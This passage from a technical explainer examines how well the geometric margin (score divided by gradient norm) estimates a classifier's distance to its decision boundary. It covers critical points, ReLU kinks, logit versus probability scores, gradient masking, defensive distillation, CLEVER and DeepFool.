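Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, reduces curvature. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) estimated the Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network's training loss with respect to the image. Only a few of its 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and they shrank considerably after 20 epochs of further training on adversarial examples. Before the adversarial training, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.2% under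 a twenty-step attack. Afterwards it classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly, so a single linear step had become almost as effective an attack as twenty steps.

It is less clear that adversarial training makes the margin itself more accurate. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the error of the linear prediction, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images, was about a hundred times smaller in two robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. But Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training left the linear range at 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels, close to its value without such training, while the predicted change shrank by a factor of about 40 at the largest training perturbation. An absolute error can fall a hundredfold partly because the gradient is smaller, but the accuracy of the margin depends on the relative error. For a fixed score, $k$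 equals $H f(x)/g^2$, so when the gradient halves, the curvature must fall to a quarter to keep $k$ the same.

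## What is the geometric margin where the gradient is zero?

The geometric margin is undefined at a critical point, because its formula divides by the norm of the gradient. If the critical point is on the decision boundary, the natural value is 0, which is the true distance and, for most common networks, also the limit of the margins at nearby inputs. If the critical point is away from the boundary, no single value is right for every score. The linear approximation there is a nonzero constant, which suggests that the boundary is infinitely far away, but the actual boundary may be close.

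### Critical points away from the boundary

Reversing the sign of the earlier score for the unit sphere gives $f(x) = 1 - \|x\|_2^2$. At the origin, the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the ratio is 1/0, even though every boundary point is at distance 1 from the origin.

The score $1 + \|x\|_2^2$ has the same value and gradient at the origin, but it has no boundary, so the correct distance is infinite. Any rule that uses only the score and the gradient gives the same distance in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

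The curvature bound still gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary when the gradient norm $g$ is zero, because it depends on the margin $r$ only through the product $gr$, which equals the score. The limit is then $\sqrt{2f(x)/H}$, where $H$ only has to bound the norm of the Hessian within that distance of the input. Both scores have $H = 2$, so the limit is 1 for each, which is exact for the first and an underestimate for the second.

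When the boundary of a smooth score encloses a bounded region, the score is zero on the region's edge and nonzero inside. Its absolute value therefore has a maximum at some point inside, where the gradient is zero. An infinite margin is wrong for at least this one input in every such region.

### Three conventions for dividing by zero

One option is to set the margin to positive infinity if the prediction is correct and negative infinity if it is wrong. This is the exact answer to the linearized problem, because the linearized function is a nonzero constant and no perturbation can bring it to zero. It is also the limit of the margin as the input approaches the critical point, provided the gradient is continuous.

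Another option is to leave the margin undefined. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, search for the boundary along the gradient direction. Their algorithm divides the gradient by its norm and doesn't handle the case where the norm is zero. This matters little for their error analysis, which concerns inputs close to a well-behaved boundary, where the gradient isn't zero.

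The third option is to add a small constant to the denominator. Elsayed and colleagues add a value such as $10^{-6}$ to prevent numerical problems. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) use the same value in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* to keep the margin from going to infinity.

| Convention | Score 1, gradient 0 | Score 0, gradient 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed infinity | $+\infty$ | no value |
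| Undefined | no value | no value |
| Constant of $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Curvature bound with $H = 2$ | 1 | 0 |
| True distance for $1 - \lVert x\rVert_2^2$, at the origin | 1 | – |
| True distance for $\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, at the origin | – | 0 |

The constant makes the result finite, but at a critical point the result is the score times a million, not a distance. Doubling the score still doubles the result, which is the problem that dividing by the gradient was meant to solve. Elsewhere the constant usually has little effect. It reduces the margin by about one part in five million when the gradient norm is 5, but halves it when the gradient norm is $10^{-6}$.

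Such values can dominate an average. If one input in a test set of 10,000 is a critical point with a score of 1, it adds 100 to the mean margin. The median hardly moves, so it is a safer summary.

A correctly classified input at a critical point appears to be very far from the boundary and adds nothing to the training loss of Elsayed and colleagues, but a misclassified one with a score gap of 1 adds about a million. Elsayed and colleagues found that clipping the loss at a threshold made training more stable when the denominator was small.

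### Critical points on the boundary

At a boundary point, the score is zero, and so is the true distance to the boundary, whatever the gradient is. If the gradient is also zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the point is a *singular point* of the boundary. The score $x_1 x_2$ has one at the origin, where the two lines that form its boundary cross. The score $x^3$ has one at $x = 0$, even though the prediction changes there just as it does at an ordinary boundary point.

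Setting the margin to 0 at a singular point gives the true distance. This extends the formula continuously only if the margin also tends to 0 as inputs approach that point. That isn't obvious, because the gradient in the denominator tends to 0 as well.

The *Łojasiewicz gradient inequality* settles the matter for real-analytic scores, which are those that equal their own Taylor series near every point. Networks built from smooth units such as tanh or the sigmoid have analytic scores. The inequality says that near any boundary point there are constants $C > 0$ and $\theta < 1$ such that

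$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge C\,|f(x)|^{\theta}.$$

In other words, the gradient can shrink only so fast compared with the score. Wherever the score is nonzero, the gradient is nonzero too, so all critical points close to the singular point are themselves on the boundary. Dividing $|f(x)|$ by both sides gives

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \frac{|f(x)|^{1-\theta}}{C}.$$

Since $1 - \theta$ is positive, the right-hand side tends to 0 as the input approaches the boundary, and so does the margin. The same argument holds in every norm, because changing the norm only changes $C$.

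The inequality also gives an upper bound on the true distance. Along a path of steepest descent on $|f|$, the quantity $|f|^{1-\theta}$ falls by at least $C(1-\theta)$ per unit of length. A path that starts at a point $x$ close enough to the singular point therefore reaches the boundary within a length of $|f(x)|^{1-\theta} / (C(1-\theta))$. For $x^n$, the constants are $C = n$ and $\theta = (n-1)/n$, and the bound equals the true distance, $|x|$.

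Scores that are not analytic may violate the inequality. The flat score $e^{-1/s}$, where $s$ is the distance to the boundary, violates it for every $\theta < 1$, although its margin $s^2$ still tends to 0. A worse case is $x^2 \sin(1/x)$, with the value 0 at $x = 0$, which *Clarke subgradients of stratifiable functions* gives as a counterexample. It has infinitely many zeros near $x = 0$, with a peak or a trough between each zero and the next. The margin becomes infinite at each peak and trough, so no value at $x = 0$ would make the margin continuous there. Replacing $x^2$ with $e^{-1/x^2}$ makes the function infinitely differentiable, but the margin still becomes infinite at points arbitrarily close to $x = 0$.

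### How wrong the margin is near a singular point

Even when the margin tends to 0, its ratio to the true distance may not tend to 1. For $x^n$ the margin is $|x|/n$, so with $n = 3$ it is a third of the true distance, however close the input is to the boundary. Taubin's result that the margin becomes accurate near the boundary doesn't apply, because it requires a nonzero gradient at the boundary point. For $x^2$, the curvature number $k$ stays at 1/2 as $x$ tends to 0, and the true distance is twice the margin, the most that the curvature bound allows when $k = 1/2$.

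In higher dimensions, the error depends on the direction from which the input approaches the zero-gradient point. For the score $x_1 x_2$ at $(e, e)$, with $e$ small and positive, the score is $e^2$ and the gradient is $(e, e)$, with norm $\sqrt{2}\,e$. The margin is therefore about $0.71e$, while the nearest boundary point is at distance $e$. At $(10e, e)$, the true distance is still $e$, but the margin is about $0.995e$. The error also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. At $(e, e)$, the margin is exact for $\ell_1$ perturbations and half the true distance for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

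The margin can differ from the true distance by an arbitrarily large factor. The boundary of $x_1^2 + x_2^3$ has a cusp, a sharp point, at the origin, and no boundary point has a positive second coordinate. The true distance from $(0.001, 0.01)$ is therefore at least 0.01, but the margin there is about 0.001, which is about ten times too small. At $(0.000001, 0.0001)$ it is about a hundred times too small. The margin is too small because the gradient comes mostly from the first term, while the distance to the boundary depends mostly on the second.

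### Why almost every threshold avoids singular points

A classifier can use a threshold $c$ other than zero and predict the sign of $f(x) - c$. This is the same as changing the bias in the last layer. A number $c$ is a *critical value* of $f$ if some critical point has the score $c$, and a *regular value* if none does. When the threshold is a regular value, the boundary has no singular points, so it is a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, without crossings or cusps.

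By Sard's theorem, the critical values of $f$ have total length zero if $f$ has at least as many continuous derivatives as the input has coordinates. Networks with infinitely differentiable units meet this condition for any input size. A threshold drawn at random from an interval is therefore a regular value with probability one. For example, the only critical value of $x_1 x_2$ is 0, so changing the threshold from 0 to 0.0001 turns the boundary from two crossing lines into the two separate branches of a hyperbola.

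This offers limited protection in practice. The gradient on the new boundary is nonzero but can be tiny. At the point $(0.01, 0.01)$ on the hyperbola, its norm is only 0.014, and the margin is accurate only for inputs much closer than 0.01 to that part of the boundary. Sard's theorem also does not rule out critical points away from the boundary. For example, zero is a regular value of $1 - \|x\|_2^2$, but the margin is still infinite at the origin.

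### Flat regions in ReLU networks

Critical points are often isolated in a smooth network, but in a ReLU network the gradient can be zero on a whole region. The score is affine on each region, so this happens wherever the active paths cancel or no path is active. For example, the score $1 - \max(0, x)$ equals 1 at every negative input and reaches zero at $x = 1$. At $x = -2$ the true distance to the decision boundary is 3, but the margin is infinite, or a million with the small constant.

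A score that is constant and nonzero on a region can't reach zero until the input leaves that region, so the distance to the nearest wall of the region is a usable lower bound on the geometric margin. In the example, the wall is at $x = 0$, which gives a bound of 2.

A flat region can also have a score of zero. The score $\max(0, x - 1) - \max(0, -x - 1)$ is zero for every $x$ from −1 to 1, so the boundary contains a whole interval of singular points. A threshold of 0.01 reduces the boundary to the single point $x = 1.01$. The inputs from −1 to 1 are still critical points, but they are no longer on the boundary, and the one at $x = 0$ is 1.01 from a change of prediction. Before the threshold moved, the margin formula gave 0/0 at these inputs, but their distance to the boundary was known to be zero because they were on it. The formula now divides a nonzero number by zero, which doesn't give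 the distance.

### Kinks and the Clarke subdifferential

The score usually has a kink on the wall between two regions, so it has no gradient there. Walls have zero volume, so a random input almost never lies on one, but software still has to return some gradient for an input that does. Common deep-learning libraries set the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, which can produce a zero gradient even where the score has no kink. For example, the score $1 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals $1 + x$, which has slope 1 everywhere, but backpropagation at $x = 0$ returns 0. The computed margin is then infinite, although the boundary is at distance 1.

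The *Clarke subdifferential* is a more careful substitute for the gradient. It is a set of vectors called Clarke subgradients. For a ReLU network, the set at an input contains the gradients of all the regions that meet there and all their weighted averages. For $|x|$ at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Where the score is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the gradient. For the score $1 + x$ above, it therefore contains only 1, not the 0 that backpropagation returns. An input is *Clarke critical* if its set contains zero.

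With this definition, Bolte and colleagues extend both theorems to a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks. Their version of Sard's theorem is stronger than the original because it shows that the scores at Clarke critical points take only finitely many values. In a ReLU network, this is because the regions, their walls and the places where walls meet form finitely many flat pieces, and the score is affine on each. Projecting a Clarke subgradient at a point on a piece onto the directions within that piece gives the slope of the score along it. If zero is a subgradient, that slope is zero and the score is constant on the piece. So each piece contributes at most one critical value.

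The Łojasiewicz inequality also holds for ReLU networks, with any Clarke subgradient in place of the gradient. A ReLU network has only finitely many different subdifferentials, and none of them contains zero at points where the score is nonzero but small enough. The subgradients at these points therefore have norms above some positive constant, so the margin tends to 0 at least as fast as the score, whichever subgradient is in the denominator.

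In *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025) apply the same inequality to the expected training loss as a function of the network's weights. They use it to show that the loss must rise at some minimum rate as the weights move away from the best ones, so here too a small loss limits how far away the weights can be.

### The smallest and the largest subgradient

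Defining a margin at a kink requires choosing which subgradient to put in the denominator. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) measures a function's local slope by the norm of its smallest Clarke subgradient and calls this the *Clarke steepness*. Moving opposite to that subgradient initially lowers the function at this rate or faster, which suits Huang's aim of guaranteeing how much progress an attack makes per unit of path length.

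A robustness estimate needs the opposite guarantee, a limit on how fast any attacker could change the score. The fastest local rate of change in a direction $v$ is the largest value of $\zeta \cdot v$ over all Clarke subgradients $\zeta$. The maximum over unit directions is the norm of the largest subgradient, so dividing the score by that norm is the cautious choice. For perturbations measured in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces the Euclidean norm.

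| Score and input | Score / smallest | Score / largest | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 - x$, four times as steep after $x = 1$; at $x = 1$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $1 - \lvert x\rvert$ at 0 | $\infty$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1 + \lvert x\rvert$ at 0 | $\infty$ | 1 | no boundary |
| $\min(1 - x_1,\ 1 - 5x_2)$ at $(0, 0)$ | 1.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores $1 - |x|$ and $1 + |x|$ have the same value and the same subdifferential at zero, so they raise the same problem as the two smooth scores at the start. Using the smallest subgradient gives a margin of infinity for both. Using the largest gives 1, which is exact for $1 - |x|$ but too small for $1 + |x|$.

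The last row of the table shows a tie between two rival classes. The correct class leads both by 1, but its lead over the second can shrink five times as fast. Chuang and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, so their margin could be 1 or 0.2, leaving aside the small constant. Using the largest subgradient always gives 0.2, the smallest ratio over the tied rivals, because the longest vector in a set of weighted averages is one of the vectors being averaged.

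This caution applies only to kinks at the input itself. If we move the input in the first row from 1 to 0.999, the only subgradient is −1, so both choices give 2.001, although the boundary is only 0.501 away. Inside a flat region, the only subgradient is zero, so both choices give infinity.

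## Why can the same classifier get different margins?

The geometric margin depends on the score function, and many score functions give the same predictions. Multiplying the score by a positive constant leaves the margin unchanged, but applying a nonlinear function to the score can change it. At an input where the usual score is 5, using the predicted probability instead makes the margin about 15 times larger, even though the decision boundary is the same. A flattened score can also prevent gradient-based methods from detecting a nearby boundary, a problem known as gradient masking. Sampling gradients around the input detects some kinds of masking but not all.

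### Scores that share a boundary

Take an input with a positive score $f$ and a correct prediction, and let $h$ be any increasing function with $h(0) = 0$. The new score $h(f)$ has the same sign as $f$ at every input, so it defines the same classifier. By the chain rule its gradient is $h'(f)\,\nabla f$, and its geometric margin is

$$\frac{h(f)}{h'(f)\,\|\nabla f\|} = \frac{h(f)}{f\,h'(f)} \cdot \frac{f}{\|\nabla f\|}.$$

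The margin changes by a factor of $h(f)/(f\,h'(f))$. This factor is at least 1 if $h$ is concave for positive scores, and at most 1 if $h$ is convex there. As the input approaches the boundary, $h(f)/f$ and $h'(f)$ both tend to $h'(0)$, so the factor tends to 1. At other inputs, it need not be close to 1.

The limit holds only if $h'(0)$ is finite and nonzero. Cubing the score makes $h'(0) = 0$, which is why the margin of $x^3$ was a third of the true distance even close to the boundary.

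Multiplying the score by a positive function of the input also preserves the boundary, but it can distort the margin more. The score $x$ has its boundary at 0, and its margin equals the distance to the boundary everywhere. The score $x e^{-x}$ has the same boundary, but its margin is $x/(1 - x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 1, twice the true distance. At $x = 1$ it is infinite, because the factor $e^{-x}$ makes the score's gradient zero there.

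The predictions alone don't determine which score to use. With the signed distance function as the score, the margin would exactly equal the distance to the decision boundary, but nobody has that function for a trained network. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "representation dependence" in a related ratio, the size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the score can change anywhere. Different scores for one classifier give different values of that ratio, but none of them exceeds the distance to the boundary, whereas the geometric margin can.

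### Logits and probabilities

Most classifiers have two natural scores. The *logits* are the raw outputs of the last layer. For two classes, the *sigmoid* function turns a single logit $f$ into the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, and the classifier predicts +1 when $p > 1/2$. So $f$ and $p - 1/2$ are both valid scores.

The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1 - p)$, and a little algebra gives

$$\frac{p - 1/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{e^{f} - e^{-f}}{2} = \sinh(f).$$

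The margin is therefore $\sinh(f)/\|\nabla f\|$ when computed from the probability and $f/\|\nabla f\|$ when computed from the logit. The two agree near the boundary, but the gap between them grows exponentially with $|f|$.

| Logit | Probability | Probability margin / logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1,101 |
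| 20 | 0.999999998 | 12 million |

Suppose the logit is linear, with value 5 and gradient norm 5 at some input. Dividing the value by the gradient norm gives 1, the exact distance to the boundary. The same formula applied to $p - 1/2$ gives 14.8, because the probability has almost stopped rising at this input and the formula extrapolates that small slope back to the boundary. Dividing $p - 1/2$ by its Lipschitz constant, 1.25, gives 0.39, which is also a poor estimate, but underestimating the distance is safer than overestimating it.

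The choice of score can also change which of two inputs looks safer. Suppose one input has logit 5 and gradient norm 10, and another has logit 2 and gradient norm 2. Their logit margins are 0.5 and 1, so the second looks safer, but their probability margins are 7.4 and 1.8, so the first does.

At a large logit such as 18, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so software that calculates the sigmoid's slope as $p(1 - p)$ gets 0 instead of a small positive number. The input then looks like a critical point even if the logit's gradient is large.

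In practice, the margin should be computed from the logit or, with several classes, from the difference between two logits. The *softmax* function, which generalizes the sigmoid, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum cancels in $\log p_y - \log p_j$, so a difference of log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits and works just as well. The logarithm of a single probability is a worse choice. In the two-class case, for example, the score $\log p - \log \tfrac{1}{2}$ has the right boundary, but at a logit of 5 its margin is about 20 times the logit margin.

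The case for logits is empirical. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured how a logit changes along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. On 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit was mostly linear along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, flat at the start. A logit can still curve with a correlation of 0.9, and the earlier section on accuracy reported large errors even with better-behaved scores than probabilities.

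### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when a model's gradients are small or uninformative even though the decision boundary is close. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses the term for defences that stop attacks by making the gradient useless, which might mean it is tiny, noisy or pointed in the wrong direction.

Most attacks start at the original input and follow the gradient. If some part of the model flattens the score around that input but leaves the boundary where it was, the attack has almost no slope to follow, so it stops early or wanders. Anyone who measures robustness by the attack's failures will conclude that the model is robust, even though the adversarial example is still there.

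The geometric margin fails for the same reason, because it divides by the small gradient at the input. The gradient can be much larger near the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that, for one probability-based attack objective, the gradient averaged $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times more.

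In the curvature bound, this corresponds to a very large $k = Hf/g^2$, where $g$ is the gradient norm and $H$ bounds the curvature. The bound then allows the true distance to be as small as about $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the margin.

A small gradient at an input can come from masking or from a score that changes slowly all the way to the boundary. In the second case, the boundary really is far away relative to the score. The score and gradient at that one input can't distinguish the two cases.

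### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this confusion is *defensive distillation*, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a softmax with a *temperature* $T$, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The procedure has four steps:

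1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that could change up to 112 input features. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy. It also made most gradients almost vanish. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the number with an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the network had become smoother around the data and so harder to fool.

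Part of the argument for defensive distillation was a derivation that assumed fixed logits, in which case raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability. In practice, the logits grow during training because a high temperature pushes all the probabilities toward equality, and the network has to learn larger logits to classify correctly, as *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth on MNIST and found that the average $\ell_1$ norm of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

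During training, the division by 100 offsets this growth. At test time the temperature drops to 1, so the logits enter the softmax at full size. The winning class then gets a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities and the gradients usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

If distillation multiplied the earlier linear logit, which has value 5 and gradient norm 5, by exactly 100, the value and the norm would both be 500. The boundary would not move, and the logit margin would still be 1. The probability margin, however, would be $\sinh(500)/500$, or about $10^{214}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed margin would be infinite because the gradient rounds to zero.

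Carlini and Wagner undid the masking by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, the attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack fooled an ordinary network on 86% of images, changing 45 pixels on average, so distillation had not made the network any harder to attack.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used a stronger attack that works directly on logits, and concluded that distillation adds only marginal value. The attack always succeeded, though distillation increased the average $\ell_2$ distance to the adversarial examples it found from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, that distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Even after the logits were rescaled, a one-step attack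 that uses only the signs of the gradient still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### CLEVER: the largest gradient nearby

One response to masking is to look at gradients around the input as well as at it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a robustness score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) on this idea. For the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$, let $g = f_c - f_j$ be the difference between their logits. The starting point is the quantity

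$$\min\left\{ \frac{g(x)}{\max_{\|z - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(z)\|_q},\; R \right\}.$$

The numerator is the same as in the geometric margin, but the denominator is the largest gradient norm within distance $R$ of the input. The ratio is capped at $R$ because gradients farther away could be larger. With the exact maximum, the capped ratio would be a lower bound on the distance to the rival's boundary, since $g$ can't fall faster than that maximum within distance $R$.

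Nobody can search the whole ball for the maximum, as an ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates. CLEVER estimates it from random samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball, calculate the gradient norm at each by backpropagation, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of the true maximum.
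4. Divide the score margin by that estimate and apply the cap, which was 5 in the experiments.

To cover every possible wrong prediction, the procedure runs once for each rival and takes the smallest result. Each run uses 512,000 gradients.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples settles into a stable distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the *reverse Weibull* family because it has a finite upper endpoint, as a bounded gradient norm must. Its cumulative distribution function is

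$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

where $a$ is the endpoint, and $b$ and $c$ (here a number, not a class) set the scale and shape. The fitted $a$ can be larger than any gradient norm in the sample, so the method allows for a peak that the samples missed. A goodness-of-fit test accepted this family for nearly all images.

An attack's distance is an upper limit on the true distance, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. CLEVER scores were usually below the attack distances. For an undefended CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the average $\ell_2$ score was 0.072, compared with 0.195 for the best attack. But on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's $\ell_2$ distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as target, the average score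 was 0.599, compared with 0.262 for the attack. Neither network had a defence that might have masked its gradients.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and gave an example where the estimate fails completely. In his example, a vulnerable network rounds its input to 255 levels per unit before the first layer. The rounding barely changes the predictions, but the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at every random sample. CLEVER then treats the score as constant and rates the network as extremely robust.

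For example, suppose a classifier rounds its input $x$ up to the next tenth and then subtracts 0.5 to get the score. At $x = 0.63$, the rounded input is 0.7 and the score is 0.2. The score reaches zero at $x = 0.5$, only 0.13 away, but the gradient is zero at every sampled point.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Random samples will still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough, but for images they have to be extremely narrow, since a single coordinate on a ramp can make the gradient nonzero. With 512,000 samples of a 3,072-coordinate CIFAR-10 image, each ramp would have to cover about one ten-billionth of a step for an 85% chance that every sample misses. This version is mainly useful as a proof that no fixed number of samples is enough.

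Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers, so in practice saturated units in a network can return a gradient of exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the saturated softmax of defensive distillation. Its random samples are also likely to fall outside a small flat patch around the input. For staircases, they adopted an existing attack technique, *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*. The network still rounds the input, but backpropagation treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable because the rounded image is close to the original.

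They tested the remedy on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. Reducing the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115. So masking did not inflate the scores.

The reply deals well with masking that the user knows about. Weng and colleagues intended CLEVER for designers with full access to their own network, who can find a rounding step and bypass it. Goodfellow had already accepted that such users might get reasonable estimates. But using logits removes saturation at the output, not in hidden layers, and the reply gives no way to detect a silent failure. The same paper also estimates $H$ in the curvature bound by sampling, so that estimate has the same weakness.

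### Current standing and useful checks

Recent work treats CLEVER as an estimate, as Goodfellow argued it should. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe such methods as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, also present CLEVER as a sampling estimate and contrast it with methods that calculate conservative bounds.

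When a geometric margin or a CLEVER score looks too good, the right check depends on what might be shrinking the gradient.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Saturated softmax | Recalculate with differences between logits |
| Numerical rounding | Count exact zeros and repeat in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Rounding or compression of the input | Bypass that step in backpropagation |
| Flat patch around the input | Compare gradients at random nearby points |
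| Unknown | Try adversarial examples made for another model |

The last check needs no gradient from the suspect model. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes attacking an ordinary network until it is confidently wrong, then giving the same images to the defended one. The attack required a confidence setting of 40 for all of these images to also fool a distilled network, compared with about 20 for a second ordinary network, so a test at a lower setting could have made distillation look effective.

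These checks can refute a claimed margin but can't confirm it. An adversarial example closer than the margin proves the margin is too large, but a failed search may just mean the search was weak. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that exposing masking often takes a slow, custom-built attack. It treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes looking for a metric that would routinely reveal it, as validation accuracy does for overfitting.

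## How close do repeated linear steps come to the true distance?

Repeated linear steps usually reach the decision boundary within a few iterations, but the point they reach may not be the nearest one. DeepFool, the best-known attack of this kind, therefore gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. On large image classifiers, this bound is often two to three times the distance that newer attacks find. A related method that searches only along the first gradient direction has a proven error bound, but only for inputs close to the boundary.

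### The geometric margin as a Newton step

Newton's method looks for a zero of a function by replacing the function with its linear approximation and moving to a point where that approximation is zero. In one dimension, the step from $x$ is $-f(x)/f'(x)$. With many input coordinates, the linear approximation is zero on a whole hyperplane, and the natural choice is the hyperplane's nearest point:

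$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

When the score is positive, this step goes against the gradient. Its length is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, so the size of the geometric margin is the length of one Newton step.

DeepFool repeats the step. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point, starting from the original input.
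2. Take the Newton step above.
3. Repeat until the score changes sign.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

With several classes, each iteration computes the ratio of score gap to gradient norm for every rival class at the current point, then steps to the linearized boundary of the rival with the smallest ratio. The target class can therefore change between iterations. Measuring distance in a different norm changes the ratio and the step in the same way as for a linear score.

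### A worked example

The score $f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$ has an elliptical boundary. At the input $(2, 1)$, the score is 4 and the gradient is $(4, 8)$, whose squared norm is 80. The first step is $-\tfrac{4}{80}(4, 8) = (-0.2, -0.4)$ and leads to $(1.8, 0.6)$.

| Steps taken | Point | Score | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | 0.559 |
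| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | 0.566 |

The score shrinks by a larger factor with each step, as is typical of Newton's method. After the first step, at most a fraction $k/2$ of the original score can remain, where $k$ is the curvature number from the two-sided bound. Here $k$ is 0.4, so the limit is 20%, and 17% of the score remained.

The nearest boundary point is $(1.665, 0.554)$, at distance 0.558. The geometric margin, 0.447, is 20% below this distance, and DeepFool's estimate, 0.566, is 1.5% above it.

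DeepFool misses the nearest boundary point because each step moves to the point on a linearized boundary that is closest to the current position rather than to the original input. When the gradient changes direction between steps, the path bends, and later steps don't correct for this.

The error can be much larger than 1.5%. The one-dimensional score $\min(4x,\ 5 - x)$ is zero at 0 and at 5, with a peak at $x = 1$. From $x = 1.1$, DeepFool follows the slope to the boundary point at 5, which is 3.9 away, although the one at 0 is only 1.1 away. Still, any input with a different prediction is at least as far away as the boundary, so the size of a successful DeepFool perturbation is always an upper bound on the distance. *DeepFool* describes the algorithm as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation.

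Stronger attacks later found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool did, although the original experiments had suggested that its results were close to the true distance. In those experiments, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's norm, and it took about one second per image. An earlier optimization attack, the best of 2015, averaged 2.4% and took over 50 seconds. A single step based on the signs of the gradient needed 12%. The agreement between DeepFool and the optimization attack doesn't show that either was close to the true distance.

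### Searching along the first gradient direction

Brau and colleagues simplify the search so they can prove a result about its error. They compute the gradient once, at the original input, and follow its direction for a distance $t$, until the true score first reaches zero.

This $t$ differs from the geometric margin, which is computed as if the score kept falling at its initial rate. The search for $t$ evaluates the score along the way. In the ellipse example, the margin is 0.447 and $t$ is 0.571.

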